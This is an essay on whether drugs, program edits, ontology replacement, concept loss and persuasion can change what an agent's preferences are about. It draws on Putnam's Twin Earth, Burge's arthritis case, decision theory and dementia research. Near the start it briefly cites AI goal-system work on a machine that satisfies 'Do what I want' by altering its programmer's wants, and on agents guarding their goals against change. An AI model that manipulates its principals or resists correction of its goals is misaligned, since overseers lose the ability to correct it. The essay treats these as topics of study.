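# Whether mind-altering interventions can change what an agent's preferences mean

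## What a preference is, and three ways an intervention can change it

A preference is an agent's ranking of one outcome above another, such as tea above coffee or peace above war. Mind-altering interventions, which here include drugs, surgery, edits to a program, and the replacement of an agent's whole picture of the world, can change its preferences. Philosophers and decision theorists usually think of this change as a reordering, in which something the agent used to rank low moves up the list. An intervention could also conceivably leave the order of the list and the agent's description of it the same, but change what the items on it stand for. Whether any intervention does this, and what happens to the old preference if one does, depends on what makes a preference about one thing and not another, which philosophers disagree about.

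The subject draws on two bodies of work. In the 1970s the philosophers Hilary Putnam and Tyler Burge argued that what a word or thought is about depends partly on the thinker's surroundings, a view called content externalism, and a long debate about mental content followed. A second discussion, about goal systems for artificial agents, began around 2008. In *Morality as Fixed Computation* (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky imagined a machine instructed to "Do what I want" and pointed out that it could succeed by altering its programmer to want something easy to supply, such as iron atoms. In the same year Steve Omohundro argued that most goal systems give an agent a reason to protect its goals from change. Stuart Armstrong took up that claim in *Motivated Value Selection* (2015) and asked how an agent that learns its values while operating might interfere with the learning.

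### Preferences, utilities and content

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) treats a preference as a subjective comparative evaluation. It is subjective because it belongs to an agent, and comparative because it sets one item against another, whereas wanting needs only one. Most philosophers take the items to be propositions, or ways the world might be. Economists more often take them to be bundles of goods, but the encyclopedia raises a good objection. Whether someone prefers a batch of wood to a crate of bricks depends on whether she means to burn the wood, build with it or carve it, so she is ranking the results rather than the goods.

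A utility function gives each outcome a number, with higher numbers for higher-ranked outcomes. In modern decision theory, the ranking comes first and the numbers only represent it. The numbers are useful because a theorist can combine them with probabilities when an agent does not know what its acts will lead to.

The content of a preference is what it is about, that is, which states of the world would satisfy it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitudes* gives the ordinary account for desires, on which the world satisfies a desire if and only if it comes to be the way the person desires it to be. This content can be hard to state exactly. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009), Nora desires tea. She might want to possess a cup soon without drinking it, possess one someday without drinking it, drink one soon, or drink one someday.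 Presumably she wants to drink one soon, but the words "I want tea" don't specify that.

Farokhi Kakesh (2023), in *Desire satisfaction and its discontents*, discusses a similar gap. Jamie says that he wants a Persian rug, but he wants it for his living room, and a rug that hangs on a wall would match what he said but leave him dissatisfied. Farokhi Kakesh attributes the problem mainly to reports of desires, which can be true without giving the complete content. So an agent's use of the same words before and after an intervention is only weak evidence that the content is the same.

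An agent's ontology is the set of kinds of things and states it uses to describe the world. Nora's includes cups, tea and the near future. A chemist might describe the same kitchen entirely in terms of molecules, and a goal about cups would then have to be translated into those terms before it could guide action. An agent is in an ontological crisis when its goal uses terms that its new ontology lacks.

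### The ideal rational agent

Much of the theory concerns an ideal rational agent, which has coherent preferences and always chooses what best satisfies them. Coherent preferences meet several conditions. If the agent ranks X above Y, it does not also rank Y above X. If it ranks X above Y and Y above Z, it ranks X above Z (transitivity). For any two outcomes, it either ranks one above the other or ranks them equally (completeness).

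The best-known argument for transitivity is a story about a stamp collector, retold in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. She prefers stamp A to B, B to C, and C to A, and she will pay ten cents for each swap to a stamp she prefers. Starting with A, she pays to swap it for C, then C for B, then B for A. She now has her original stamp and thirty cents less, and the dealer can start over. The argument relies on the disputable assumption that she will pay something for every swap, whatever she has already paid. Real people may well have circular preferences.

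Theorists use the ideal agent anyway, partly because it is easier to reason about. For this reason, Armstrong restricts his analysis to agents that maximise expected utility and revise their beliefs by Bayes's rule (the standard formula for updating probabilities on evidence). An ideal agent's beliefs and preferences are also separate, so a theorist can change one, hold the other fixed, and work out what the agent would then do. They need not be separate in a human brain, where a drug that alters taste may well alter memory and attention too. However, the theorist lists the possible outcomes at the start and takes the meaning of each one for granted.

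### One tea drinker, three interventions

Suppose Nora is deciding whether to walk to a café that might not serve tea. For her, the walk has a utility of 20 if she gets tea and −10 if she doesn't, and staying at home has a utility of 0. She thinks it 40 per cent likely that the café has tea. (The figures come from David Strohmaier and Michael Messerli's *Preference Change* (2023), where the example is a student applying to a university.) The expected utility of an act is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. For the walk, it is 0.4 × 20 + 0.6 × (−10) = 2, which is more than the 0 for staying at home, so she goes.

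Now a medicine makes tea taste foul to her, which changes her ranking. The walk with tea drops from 20 to −5, below staying at home. The sum becomes 0.4 × (−5) + 0.6 × (−10) = −8, so she stays in.

Or suppose that a hypnotist leaves her taste alone but convinces her that the café has almost certainly run out, so that her probability of getting a cup falls to 0.1. The sum is now 0.1 × 20 + 0.9 × (−10) = −7, and again she stays in. The hypnotist has changed only her belief. She ranks the outcomes as before and would still be glad of a cup if somebody brought her one. Someone who saw only that she stayed home could not tell whether the medicine or the hypnotist was responsible, but could find out by offering her a cup and seeing whether she wanted it.

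A third intervention changes the concept Nora thinks with. Whatever in her mind used to stand for an infusion of leaves from the tea bush now stands for an infusion of camomile flowers. She still gives "a walk with tea at the end" a utility of 20, she still thinks it 40 per cent likely, the sum still comes to 2, and she still goes for the walk. At the café she picks camomile, calls it tea, and drinks it with satisfaction. The numbers in her calculation are unchanged, but a different state of the world now satisfies her.

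A change of vocabulary alone would not have the third effect. In parts of northern England "tea" means the evening meal, and if Nora moved there and picked up the usage, she would like the drink as much as before. The third effect requires the value to stay attached to an inner representation while what the representation stands for changes. Let *r* be an inner representation, *v*(*r*) the number that the agent gives it, *P* the agent's probabilities, and *c*(*r*) the set of states of the world that *r* is about. The medicine altered *v*, the hypnotist altered *P*, and the third intervention altered only *c*. Textbook decision theory assigns utilities directly to outcomes, so it has no *c* to alter.

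An earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* makes a similar division. It notes that future preferences may differ from present ones because the things compared have changed, because beliefs about them have changed, or because the agent's evaluation has changed. But the first category also includes cases where the world changes while the preference is still about the same thing, such as when the café starts buying worse tea.

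A theorist who lists outcomes in her own terms rather than Nora's will record the third intervention as a change of ranking, since Nora used to choose one plant and now chooses another, even though the ranking on Nora's own list is the same. Anyone who holds that preferences are only a shorthand for choices, as the economist Paul Samuelson proposed in 1938, has to treat the theorist's record as complete, which makes the third effect the same as the first. Strohmaier and Messerli reject that position and take preferences to be mental states that cause choices, because a redescription of behaviour could not explain it. The third effect is a separate possibility only if something like their view is right.

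Even then it is the hard case, because Nora is badly placed to notice it. If she asks herself whether she has always liked tea, she uses the altered concept to ask, and she may also use it to recall her memories of liking tea, in which case she will answer yes. Outsiders can explain her reaching for the camomile in three ways: she mistakes it for tea, she has come to like it better than tea, or her preference for "tea" is now about camomile. If she keeps drinking after being told which plant is in the cup, that seems to rule out the first explanation, since someone who was merely mistaken would stop. The other two predict the same behaviour. They differ over whether her earlier and later thoughts about "tea" concerned the same stuff, and watching her will not settle that without a theory of content. On an externalist theory, even the first explanation may become possible again, because her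 history and her neighbours' usage could mean that her thought is still about the tea bush, whatever has happened in her head.

### Learned change and fundamental change

Decision theorists mostly distinguish two kinds of preference change. Strohmaier and Messerli illustrate the first, which they call derived, with a choice between two lottery tickets. Someone is indifferent between the tickets until she learns that the left-hand one is the winner, and then she prefers it. She wanted a winning ticket all along, and her preference changed because she gained information. The second kind involves fundamental preferences. A preference is fundamental, in their sense, when no other preference, together with the agent's beliefs, grounds or justifies it. If a person keeps giving reasons for her preferences, she eventually reaches something she just likes, such as the smell of old books. A fundamental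 preference change occurs when she gains or loses a preference of this sort, or when one she already has changes.

A model by the decision theorist Richard Jeffrey, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out, makes the first kind of change precise. The agent gives a value *u*(*w*) to each possible world *w*, a world being one complete way that things might be. The value *U*(*X*) of a proposition *X* is then the average of *u* over the worlds where *X* is true, weighted by probability. When the agent learns that some proposition *A* is true, the new value of *X* is the old value of *A* and *X* together:

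*U*ₐ(*X*) = *U*(*A* ∩ *X*)

The agent no longer counts the worlds in which *A* is false, but *u* is unchanged. In these terms, a fundamental change is a change in *u*.

Whether an intervention works through information or a drug does not determine whether the change it makes is derived or fundamental. Strohmaier and Messerli describe an outgoing person who reads a letter about the death of a loved one and loses all taste for company. The information caused this change, but not by bearing on some deeper preference that parties used to serve, so the change is fundamental.

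Some economists have denied that fundamental preferences change. George Stigler and Gary Becker argued in 1977 that tastes are stable and that apparent changes come from changes in prices, income and information. Their heroin addict has a constant taste for euphoria, which heroin produces, but using heroin now makes euphoria harder to produce later. Their follower of fashion wanted shoulder pads only for social distinction, which shoulder pads no longer provide. Strohmaier and Messerli reply that heroin interferes with the nervous system, which is where preferences are if they are mental states, so it would be surprising if it left every fundamental preference intact. They add that the assumptions needed to keep tastes constant can be as ad hoc as the taste changes they are meant to replace. Their reply seems right, at least for drugs and brain damage.

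Stigler and Becker keep the ranking fixed by redescribing what it ranks, for example as euphoria instead of heroin, or distinction instead of clothes. So whether a preference has changed depends on what one takes its content to have been.

The third intervention on Nora does not fit obviously into the twofold distinction. Strohmaier and Messerli use the framework of the statistician Leonard Savage, which separates acts, states of the world and consequences. They count a change as fundamental if it alters how the agent orders the consequences, or if it alters the acts, states or consequences themselves. Nora's case is closer to the second kind, although her list looks the same on paper. Strohmaier and Messerli also survey a logic of preference change by Sven Ove Hansson with four basic operations, in which an agent gains or loses a preference, or gains or loses an alternative to rank. In all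 four, the letter *A* denotes the same alternative before and after, which might not be true in Nora's case.

### Replacement or reinterpretation

Suppose the third intervention has taken place. We could say that a preference for camomile has replaced Nora's preference for tea, or that she has had a single preference throughout and its content has changed. The choice matters to anyone who wants to do right by her. A friend who brings her camomile satisfies her original preference on the second description, but not on the first.

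The dispute arises partly because people count preferences in different ways. Strohmaier and Messerli describe a citizen who prefers democracy both for its own sake and because she thinks it is better at fighting corruption. She has one preference if we count by content and two if we count by source. They think the choice between these is partly a matter of psychology. In Nora's case, counting by content makes every change of content a replacement by definition, whereas counting by source allows the same state, with the same history and role in her mind, to survive a change in what it is about.

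Theories of desire also differ on whether a desire can survive a change in its object. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on desire, the most widely held theory is that to desire something is to be disposed to take whatever actions one believes likely to bring it about. The thing desired is part of that definition, so a disposition to bring about something else is a different desire. Functionalists hold that a desire is an internal state that plays enough of a typical set of causal roles, and such a state might well persist while its object changes. For interpretationists such as Donald Davidson, a desire is a state of the whole organism that observers ascribe to make sense of its behaviour, and there may be no inner item that could persist through the change.

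The same disagreement came up over moral words in the comments on Yudkowsky's post. He had argued that when a person says "I should", she is asking a fixed question that she may be unable to write out. The philosopher Toby Ord asked whether, if her preferences later change, she meant something different by "should" before and after, or was wrong at one of the two times. Yudkowsky answered that it depends on how the change happened. He said the question includes a readiness to respond to arguments, so a person who changes her mind in a way her original outlook allows for stays within the same frame of reference. If an unfriendly machine reprograms her brain, her frame of reference has changed, and something other than "should" now directs her actions. He said he approves of a change that comes from learning a fact, but not one that comes from a dose of a drug.

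Separating facts from drugs is a sensible first division, but it is at best a rough stand-in for separating changes that a person's original outlook would accept from changes that it would not. A commenter objected that Yudkowsky would distrust an artificial agent that persuaded him only by telling him new facts. Yudkowsky agreed, and added that he would trust some such agents to give him drugs.

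Ord also raised a deeper difficulty. Suppose a person's first outlook approves of her second, and her second approves of her third, but her first does not approve of her third. Ord asked whether two good changes had then made a bad one. The case is also a reason not to use approval as the test of whether a preference has survived. If the first preference is the same as the second, and the second is the same as the third, then the first must be the same as the third. But the first outlook can approve of the second, and the second of the third, without the first approving of the third, so an earlier outlook's approval of a later one cannot be what makes a preference the same in both.

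## Procedures that alter what a preference is about

In Nora's story, the third intervention made her concept of tea stand for camomile by some unspecified means. At least five procedures might have this kind of effect. Someone could edit the detector or concept that a goal uses, replace the agent's whole model of the world, destroy one of its concepts, alter another mind whose wants the goal mentions, or reshape a concept through persuasion and learning. The procedures differ in which parts of the agent they leave unchanged, and for several of them it is doubtful whether the content of the preference changes at all.

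### The copper and brass agent

The simplest procedure is to edit an agent's detector, as an invented example can illustrate. An agent gains 1 for each object labelled A and 0 for each object labelled B. Its detector labels copper A and brass B. The agent knows that the left box holds 6 copper objects and the right box holds 10 brass ones. The left box is worth 6 to it and the right box is worth 0, so it takes the left box.

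Three different interventions would each send it to the right box.

| Intervention | What the agent believes is in the boxes | Value of left box | Value of right box |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Left: 6 copper (A). Right: 10 brass (B) | 6 | 0 |
| Swap the utilities of A and B | Left: 6 copper (A). Right: 10 brass (B) | 0 | 10 |
| Swap the detector's labels | Left: 6 copper (B). Right: 10 brass (A) | 0 | 10 |
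| Make it believe the boxes have been exchanged | Left: 10 brass (B). Right: 6 copper (A) | 0 | 6 |

Looking inside the boxes undoes the false belief, because the agent sees copper on the left and goes left. Looking does not undo the other two interventions. An agent with swapped utilities sees brass on the right, labels it B, and now values B. An agent with swapped labels sees the same brass but labels it A, which it has always valued. Both agents take the right box with full knowledge of what is in it.

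No other pair of boxes would distinguish these two agents, provided they know the contents. Let *d*(*x*) be the label that the original detector gives to object *x*, *v* the original utility of a label, and *s* the operation that exchanges A and B. The agent with swapped utilities applies the old detector and then the new utilities, while the agent with swapped labels applies the new detector and then the old utilities. Both value the object at *v*(*s*(*d*(*x*))). A box of *m* copper and *n* brass objects was worth *m* to the original agent and is worth *n* to either of the altered ones. If an engineer makes both swaps, they cancel out and the agent collects copper as before, so unchanged choices don't prove that the agent is unaltered.

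### What could tell the two edits apart

The two agents may still act differently because of their memories. Suppose that before any edit the agent visited two warehouses and stored the beliefs "the north warehouse holds A objects" and "the south warehouse holds B objects". Both beliefs were true at the time, when A meant copper and B meant brass. After a swap of utilities, the agent wants B objects, so it goes south and finds the brass it now values. After a swap of the detector's labels, the agent still wants A objects, so it goes north, finds copper, which it now labels B, and gains nothing.

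This difference may be short-lived. The agent that went north can correct its records and go south next time. An engineer could also prevent the mistake by swapping the labels in the agent's memory as well as in the detector. Swapping A and B everywhere, in the detector, the memory and the utilities, would only change the names, so swapping them in the detector and the memory but not in the utilities produces an agent that behaves exactly like the one with swapped utilities. The detector edit looks like a distinct kind of change only because other parts of the agent still use the labels in the old way. As the engineer updates more of those parts to match, the edit more closely resembles an ordinary change of ranking under new names.

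Some stored beliefs could lead the agent to doubt its detector, as well as send it to the wrong warehouse. For instance, it might have recorded that A objects consist of a single element. After the edit, it tests a few objects labelled A and finds zinc in them. It could conclude that it was wrong about A objects or that its detector has gone wrong. It can draw the second conclusion only if it treats the detector as fallible evidence of something other than the label, namely copper, because the detector cannot be wrong if being A just means getting the label A.

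The description of the agent leaves open which of these is right. "Gains 1 for each object labelled A" could mean that the agent values copper and uses the label to find it, or that it values whatever gets the label. On the second reading, the detector edit changed which objects get the label but not the content of the preference, because the agent wanted objects labelled A all along.

One argument seems to force the latter reading on every agent, but its conclusion doesn't follow from its premise. The essay *The Domain of Your Utility Function* defines a perception-determined utility function as one that depends only on the signals a mind receives from the world. Pleasure minus pain would be an example, but the number of living humans would not. According to the argument, the outside world affects an agent's decisions only through its mind, so the agent must be evaluating states of its mind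 and can choose only between anticipated experiences. The premise is plausible, but a walker's decisions may depend entirely on her map while she is still trying to reach the station and not a mark on the paper. To find out whether an agent values copper or labels, we could describe the detector edit to it beforehand and offer to make the detector label everything A. An agent that wants copper has reason to refuse, and one that wants labels has reason to accept. The delusion box, a device that feeds an agent whatever signals it likes, raises the same issue for ideal agents.

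### Replacing the picture of the world

A more drastic procedure keeps the wording of the goal but replaces the model in which the goal was defined. Suppose the copper agent's engineers give it a new model that contains only atoms and their positions. Its goal still awards 1 for each copper object, but the new model doesn't represent anything as an object.

The engineers could tell the agent to count separate lumps of copper, or to count copper atoms. Offered six 10-gram rings or a one-kilogram bar, the agent will take the rings if it counts lumps and the bar if it counts atoms. Its old choices favour counting lumps, since it used to prefer six small things to one large one. But if the agent never encountered rings soldered together, those choices may not settle whether six soldered rings are one object or six. The old preference may have been indefinite about such cases, and if so, any complete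 translation adds something to it.

*Ontological Crisis*, a reference entry on LessWrong, a discussion site about reasoning and AI, gives the human example of a believer who loses faith in God. Her motives came from a particular view of life and may now seem obsolete or even nonsensical, and she has to rebuild her preferences to suit her new view. The entry mentions Peter de Blanc's 2011 proposal for mapping an artificial agent's old ontology into its new one so that its utility function can be carried over. According to the entry, an agent without such a method might keep using its old goals, with dangerous results, or it might lose all ability to understand the world and so pose no threat.

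The believer is a less clear case than the entry suggests. If she wanted God to be pleased with her, she may still understand what that would have involved and merely think it will never happen. In that case her belief has changed, as Nora's did under the hypnotist, but her old preference has the same content. She is in an ontological crisis in the strict sense only if the idea of pleasing God no longer makes sense to her, so that she can't say what would have satisfied the preference, and many people who lose their faith can easily say this.

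### Losing a concept

A procedure might remove one distinction from the agent's model instead of replacing the whole model. If the copper agent's detector stops distinguishing copper from brass, the result depends on how it labels the two metals. If it labels both A, the boxes are worth 6 and 10 and the agent goes right. If it labels both B, the agent has no reason to prefer either box. If it gives both a new label, C, the agent has no utility for C until somebody supplies one. The utilities of A and B are the same in all three cases, so they don't determine which one will happen.

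An agent can also lose the ability to recognise something while keeping the concept of it. A man who loves red roses and loses his colour vision can still want red roses and ask the florist to pick them out. For his preference to lose its content, he would have to lose more than the ability to recognise red.

Semantic dementia, a progressive brain disease, seems to take away concepts as well as words. *An update on semantic dementia* describes patients who can repeat a word such as "violin" but have no idea what it means. They lose unfamiliar words first and common ones later. They also do badly on tests of colours, sounds and the uses of objects, even when these tests require no naming, so the loss is not limited to vocabulary. The disease might erase this knowledge or only block access to it, and *Semantic Dementia Shows both Storage and Access Disorders of Semantic Memory* argues that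 it does some of each.

Patients' choices of food often change too. *Two cases of food aversion with semantic dementia* (Thompson, Clark and colleagues, 2016) cites earlier series of patients in which around 60 to 70 per cent became selective eaters or took up food fads. One of the paper's own patients, a retired social worker, limited herself almost entirely to soy milk, raspberries and porridge. Forgetting what other foods were may not explain her diet, because her loss of appetite began about ten years before the clinic saw her and her trouble finding words about seven years before. She had also become convinced that she was overweight. The researchers say it is unclear how far such changes come from a failure to attach meaning to food or to feelings of hunger and fullness.

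The most useful experiment for this question separates knowing a flavour from liking it. In *Flavour processing in semantic dementia*, Piwnica-Worms, Omar and colleagues (2010) gave jelly beans to three patients with semantic dementia and six healthy people. They used 20 flavours in ten usual combinations, such as chocolate with coffee, and ten unusual ones. Participants tasted the two beans in each pair one after the other and had to say whether the flavours were the same and whether they usually went together. They also had to choose the second flavour from three labelled pictures. In a separate test, they tasted both beans at once and rated the combination as pleasant, neutral or unpleasant.

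The three patients with semantic dementia could tell flavours apart as well as the healthy participants. But none of them did meaningfully better than chance at judging whether flavours usually went together, while every healthy participant got at least 74 per cent right. The two patients with more advanced disease were also close to chance at identifying flavours, though the third was at the bottom of the healthy range. One patient did not complete the pleasantness test. The other two tended to find the usual combinations pleasant and the unusual ones unpleasant, and their scores overlapped those of healthy people.

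These two patients had lost knowledge about flavours, but apparently not the corresponding likes and dislikes. If so, part of a food preference is attached to a taste and doesn't depend on a concept. Nora might still enjoy tea after losing the concept of tea, although it is hard to see how she could set out for a café to get some. The experiment included only two patients and did not test wants that require plans, such as going out for tea. It does suggest that losing a concept need not redirect a preference to something new, as the third intervention redirected Nora's, and may instead leave the liking in place while the plans that depended on the concept are lost.

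In a larger study of eating in daily life, *Establishing links between abnormal eating behaviours and semantic deficits in dementia*, Vignando, Rumiati and colleagues (2020) tested 23 patients with several kinds of dementia and 21 healthy people. The worse patients did on tests of semantic memory, the more their eating habits and food preferences had changed. Both problems were associated with shrinkage of the temporal lobes. Vignando and colleagues conclude that the semantic deficits underlie the changes in eating, but a correlation can't establish this, since the same damage might cause each problem separately. A press release from their institute, SISSA (*Dementia and eating disorders*, 2019), says more cautiously that the changes depend on semantic memory "to some extent".

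At least two findings favour the cautious version. First, changes in eating are also common in related diseases that do not start with the loss of concepts. *Eating behaviour profiles across the frontotemporal dementia spectrum* reviewed the records of 58 patients and found such changes in 57.1 per cent of those with semantic dementia, 63.3 per cent of those with a non-fluent speech disorder and 85.7 per cent of those with the behavioural form of frontotemporal dementia, but the differences were not statistically significant. Second, semantic dementia can damage pleasure itself. *Anhedonia in Semantic Dementia* studied 28 patients and found a clinically significant loss of pleasure in those whose right temporal lobe had shrunk more than the left, but not in those with mainly left-sided damage. A patient who stops choosing a food may therefore have lost the concept of it, the enjoyment of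 it, or both. The clinical evidence makes it fairly likely that losing concepts can change what people choose, but none of these studies shows a preference that survived and came to be about something else.

### Altering a mind that the goal mentions

Some preferences refer to what another person wants. Suppose a father wants his daughter to have whatever toy she most wants for her birthday. She wants a kite, so he plans to buy one. Then an advertisement makes her want a plastic robot, and when he learns this, he buys the robot. The advertiser did not change the father's ranking or his concepts, and his only new belief is about what his daughter wants. Yet a different purchase now satisfies his preference. Yudkowsky's machine with the instruction "Do what I want" could be redirected in the same way, except that the machine itself might change what the person wants.

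The advertisement may not have changed the content of the father's preference. If he wanted his daughter to have whatever she wanted, the same outcomes satisfy him before and after, namely those in which she gets what she wants. The advertisement changed what she wants, and therefore how he can bring about such an outcome. If he instead wanted her to have the kite, because she wanted it when he decided, his preference is also unchanged, and the robot does not satisfy it. The content changes only if he wants her to have the particular thing she wants at the moment, and silently updates which thing that is. The procedure still matters in practice, because anyone who can change what the daughter wants can influence what the father does without interacting with him.

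### Reshaping a concept through experience or argument

People's concepts also shift in the ordinary course of experience. *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment* (Levari, Gilbert and colleagues, 2018) reports seven studies in which people judged whether each item in a long series fell under a concept. The first study analysed the answers of 21 students who saw 1,000 dots, ranging from very purple to very blue, and said whether each one was blue. After the first 200 dots, the experimenters made blue dots rarer for some of the students. By the last 200, those students were calling dots blue that they had earlier called not blue, while the other students' answers had hardly changed.

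In later versions of the study, the experimenters tried to stop the shift. It occurred even when they told participants that blue dots would definitely become rarer, and even when they told them to be consistent and paid them for it. When blue dots became more common, the shift went in the opposite direction. In the final study, which was closer to real choices, participants played members of an ethics board and decided whether to allow 240 proposed experiments. Once clearly unethical proposals became rare, participants began to reject ambiguous ones that they would have allowed at the start.

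Nothing in the procedure gave the board members a reason to disapprove of unethical research more strongly. They presumably wanted to stop it as much as before, but the same desire led them to stop more experiments. The change in frequency alone seems to have produced this effect. The participants took no drugs, heard no argument, and learned no facts about the ambiguous proposals. The effect therefore falls between the two kinds of change that Yudkowsky contrasted.

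It is unclear how general the effect is. Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021) point out that people searching images for a rare target usually become stricter and miss more of the targets that are there. So rarity can widen or narrow what a person counts as an instance, depending on the task.

It is also unclear whether the participants' concepts changed. Levari and colleagues say that when yellow bananas become scarce, a shopper's concept of "ripe" should expand to include speckled ones, but that when violent crime becomes scarce, a police officer's concept of "assault" should not expand to include jaywalking. One could describe both examples without supposing that the content of anyone's preference changed. The shopper may have wanted the ripest bananas on offer all along, and an officer who began to count jaywalking as assault would be misapplying a category that the law defines. The content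 of the officer's preference would change only if the way she sorts cases determines what her concept is about, regardless of the law and other people's usage.

Persuasion works on concepts more openly, because the persuader gives reasons. According to Levari and colleagues, Webster's dictionary defined aggression in 1960 as "an unprovoked attack or invasion", and the concept can now include making too little eye contact. A friend might persuade a woman who has always hated aggression to count a deliberate snub as a form of it. If the friend showed her that snubs do the same sort of harm as attacks, she might reasonably say she has discovered what she was against all along. If the friend merely got her used to a wider use of the word, it seems more accurate to say that her hatred of aggression now covers something new. She may not be able to tell which happened, particularly if the friend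 did some of both.

### Changing the surroundings and leaving the brain alone

The dot experiments changed both the surroundings and the participants, who began to sort dots differently. A case in which only the surroundings change gives a purer contrast. Suppose the suppliers who stock the copper agent's warehouses replace copper with a new alloy that the agent's detector cannot distinguish from copper. They replace one object in a hundred in the first year, and more each year until no copper is left. The detector labels the alloy A, and the agent goes on collecting A objects. Its program and utilities stay the same throughout.

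In the first year, it is natural to say that the agent wants copper and that the suppliers are cheating it. That description is less natural after a century in which the agent has met only the alloy, and some philosophers would say that its preference is now about the alloy. They discuss human versions of the case under the name "slow switching". After a detector edit, an engineer could find the altered line by comparing the agent's present program with an old copy. In the alloy case, the comparison would show no change, so if the preference's content has changed, the change must consist in the agent's history or its surroundings.

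## What fixes the content of a preference

The alloy case changes nothing inside the agent, so judging it requires a theory of content. Such a theory explains what determines *c*(*r*), the set of states of the world that a representation *r* is about. Philosophers have proposed at least four determinants: a state's links to other inner states, its causal history, its biological or designed function, and the interpretation that makes best sense of the agent. These accounts often imply different answers about whether an intervention has changed what an agent wants.

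### Internal role

On an internal-role account, *c*(*r*) depends on which signals produce *r* and which other thoughts and actions *r* leads to. Nora's concept is a concept of tea because the smell of tea triggers it and because it leads her to think of kettles and caffeine and to go to cafés. Vladimir Nesov's idea of defining a preference by the agent's program alone is an extreme version of a similar view.

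The view that a preference's content depends on how its labels are linked to signals and beliefs has trouble with an agent that wants A objects and whose detector used to label copper A and brass B but now does the reverse. The edit changed which signal produces the label A, but not the agent's beliefs about A objects, such as that they consist of a single element. If the signal matters most, the agent now wants brass. If the beliefs matter most, it still wants copper, and its detector mislabels both metals. If every link matters equally, the content has changed, but it also changes whenever the agent learns something new about A objects, so hardly any preference would keep the same content for a day. A defender of this view has to say which links count or accept that sameness of content comes in degrees.

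The answer is clearer if the engineer also swaps the labels in the agent's memory. A then has every link that B used to have, except for its value, so it has B's old content. The edit therefore amounts to a change of ranking.

When an agent loses a concept, the concept's content fades as its links to other concepts disappear. The two jelly-bean tasters with semantic dementia who kept their likes and dislikes had lost much of what they knew about flavours. An internal-role theorist would say that each still liked a certain taste, but no longer liked it as the taste of chocolate, for example. If a damaged detector labels both copper and brass "A", then "A" comes to mean "copper or brass".

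On this account, the alloy makes no difference to what the agent wants. It produces the same signal as copper and leaves every inner link unchanged, so the agent always wanted something the alloy could supply.

### Twin Earth

Hilary Putnam's 1975 Twin Earth argument is the best-known reason to doubt that inner links are enough. Putnam started from two assumptions that he thought philosophers had accepted without argument. One is that knowing what a term means is just being in a certain psychological state, one that doesn't require anything but the thinker to exist. The other is that a term's meaning determines its extension, the set of things it applies to. Together they imply that two people in the same psychological state must use a term for the same things.

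Putnam then imagined Twin Earth, a planet almost exactly like Earth except that its lakes and taps contain XYZ, his abbreviation for a long chemical formula, instead of H₂O. XYZ looks and tastes like water and quenches thirst. In 1750, nobody on either planet could tell the two liquids apart. Oscar₁ lives on Earth and Oscar₂ on Twin Earth, and they have the same feelings, thoughts and inner monologue. According to Putnam, Oscar₁'s word "water" applies to H₂O and Oscar₂'s to XYZ. If so, the two men are in the same psychological state but their words have different extensions, and the two assumptions can't both be true.

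Putnam argued that the word "water" already excluded XYZ in 1750, and that chemists did not narrow its meaning later. When someone explains the word by pointing to a glass and saying "this is water", he intends it to cover whatever is the same liquid as most of the stuff that people around him call water. Finding out whether another sample is the same liquid may take a great deal of research. An English speaker of 1750 who called XYZ "water" would therefore have been mistaken, although nobody could yet have corrected him. Putnam also noted that he could not tell an elm from a beech and had the same concept of both, yet his word "elm" applied only to elms.

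Tyler Burge extended Putnam's argument about words to attitudes, including desires. In Burge's *Other Bodies*, Adam knows no chemistry and hopes that there is some water within twenty miles. His counterpart on Twin Earth uses the same words, but hopes for the local liquid, which Burge calls "twater". (Human bodies contain water, so the two can't be exact physical duplicates, but Burge points out that the story could be about aluminium instead.) Different states of the world would satisfy the two hopes. If Adam woke up on Twin Earth and found a glass of twater, he would drink it happily, but his hope for water would still be unsatisfied.

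This conclusion seems less important for desires than for beliefs. Adam presumably hopes for water because he is thirsty, and XYZ would quench his thirst even though it isn't water. A chemist who needed H₂O for an experiment would lose more by getting XYZ instead. So even if Putnam is right about the word "water", the hidden nature of a thing matters only to some preferences. If Nora likes tea fundamentally for its taste, a perfect imitation would give her what she likes.

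The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Externalism About the Mind* surveys several replies. Some philosophers distrust the argument because it rests on intuitions, which may vary between cultures. Others accept Putnam's verdict but say the twins share a second kind of content, called narrow content. Jerry Fodor proposed that narrow content is a function that takes a thinker's surroundings and returns an ordinary content. Oscar₁ and Oscar₂ share one function, which returns water on Earth and twater on Twin Earth. If *f* is this function, then *c*(*r*) = *f*(surroundings).

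Fodor's proposal distinguishes two procedures, since editing the detector changes *f*, while replacing copper with the alloy changes only the surroundings. But Robert Stalnaker and Ned Block objected that such a function isn't really content, because nothing in the world makes it true or false. Nothing in the world satisfies it either, so a friend who knew Nora's *f*, but not which planet she came from, would not know what to bring her.

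### The arthritis case

According to a causal-history account, *c*(*r*) depends on what caused *r* in the thinker's past, either through direct contact or through other speakers. In Putnam's example, the content differs because the liquid is different. *Individualism and the mental* (Burge 1979) describes a case in which the content differs because other people talk differently.

A man has many ordinary beliefs about arthritis. He thinks, correctly, that he has had it for years and that it hurts more in his wrists than in his ankles. He also tells his doctor he fears it has spread to his thigh. The doctor explains that arthritis is an inflammation of the joints, and the man gives up the belief.

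Burge then imagines the man living through the same bodily history, with the same pains and inner speech, in a different community, where doctors and dictionaries also use "arthritis" for various other rheumatoid ailments, including the trouble in his thigh. Burge argues that the man there has no thoughts about arthritis, because no word he knows means arthritis and it is hard to see how else he could have picked up the notion. His body and experiences are the same in both situations, but the contents of his thoughts differ.

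Suppose the man wants to be rid of his "arthritis". A treatment that clears up his joints but leaves his thigh aching would satisfy this desire in the first community but not in the second. He would want the pain in his thigh to stop in both communities, so once again the external difference affects only one of his desires.

Tim Crane objected that a man with the same dispositions in both situations has the same concept in both. He argued that the man has the broader concept all along and misuses the public word in the first community. McKinsey argues that the example doesn't show that the content of every attitude depends on the thinker's social surroundings. The best evidence for Burge is that the man accepts the correction and seems to learn something about the disease he was already thinking about, as well as about a word. If so, the argument applies mainly to people who defer to others'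 usage. The copper agent defers to nobody, so if its history fixes its content, it must do so through the objects the agent has encountered.

The argument also compares one man in two communities. It doesn't show that a person's desires change content when he moves to another community, or when his own community redefines a word.

### Slow switching

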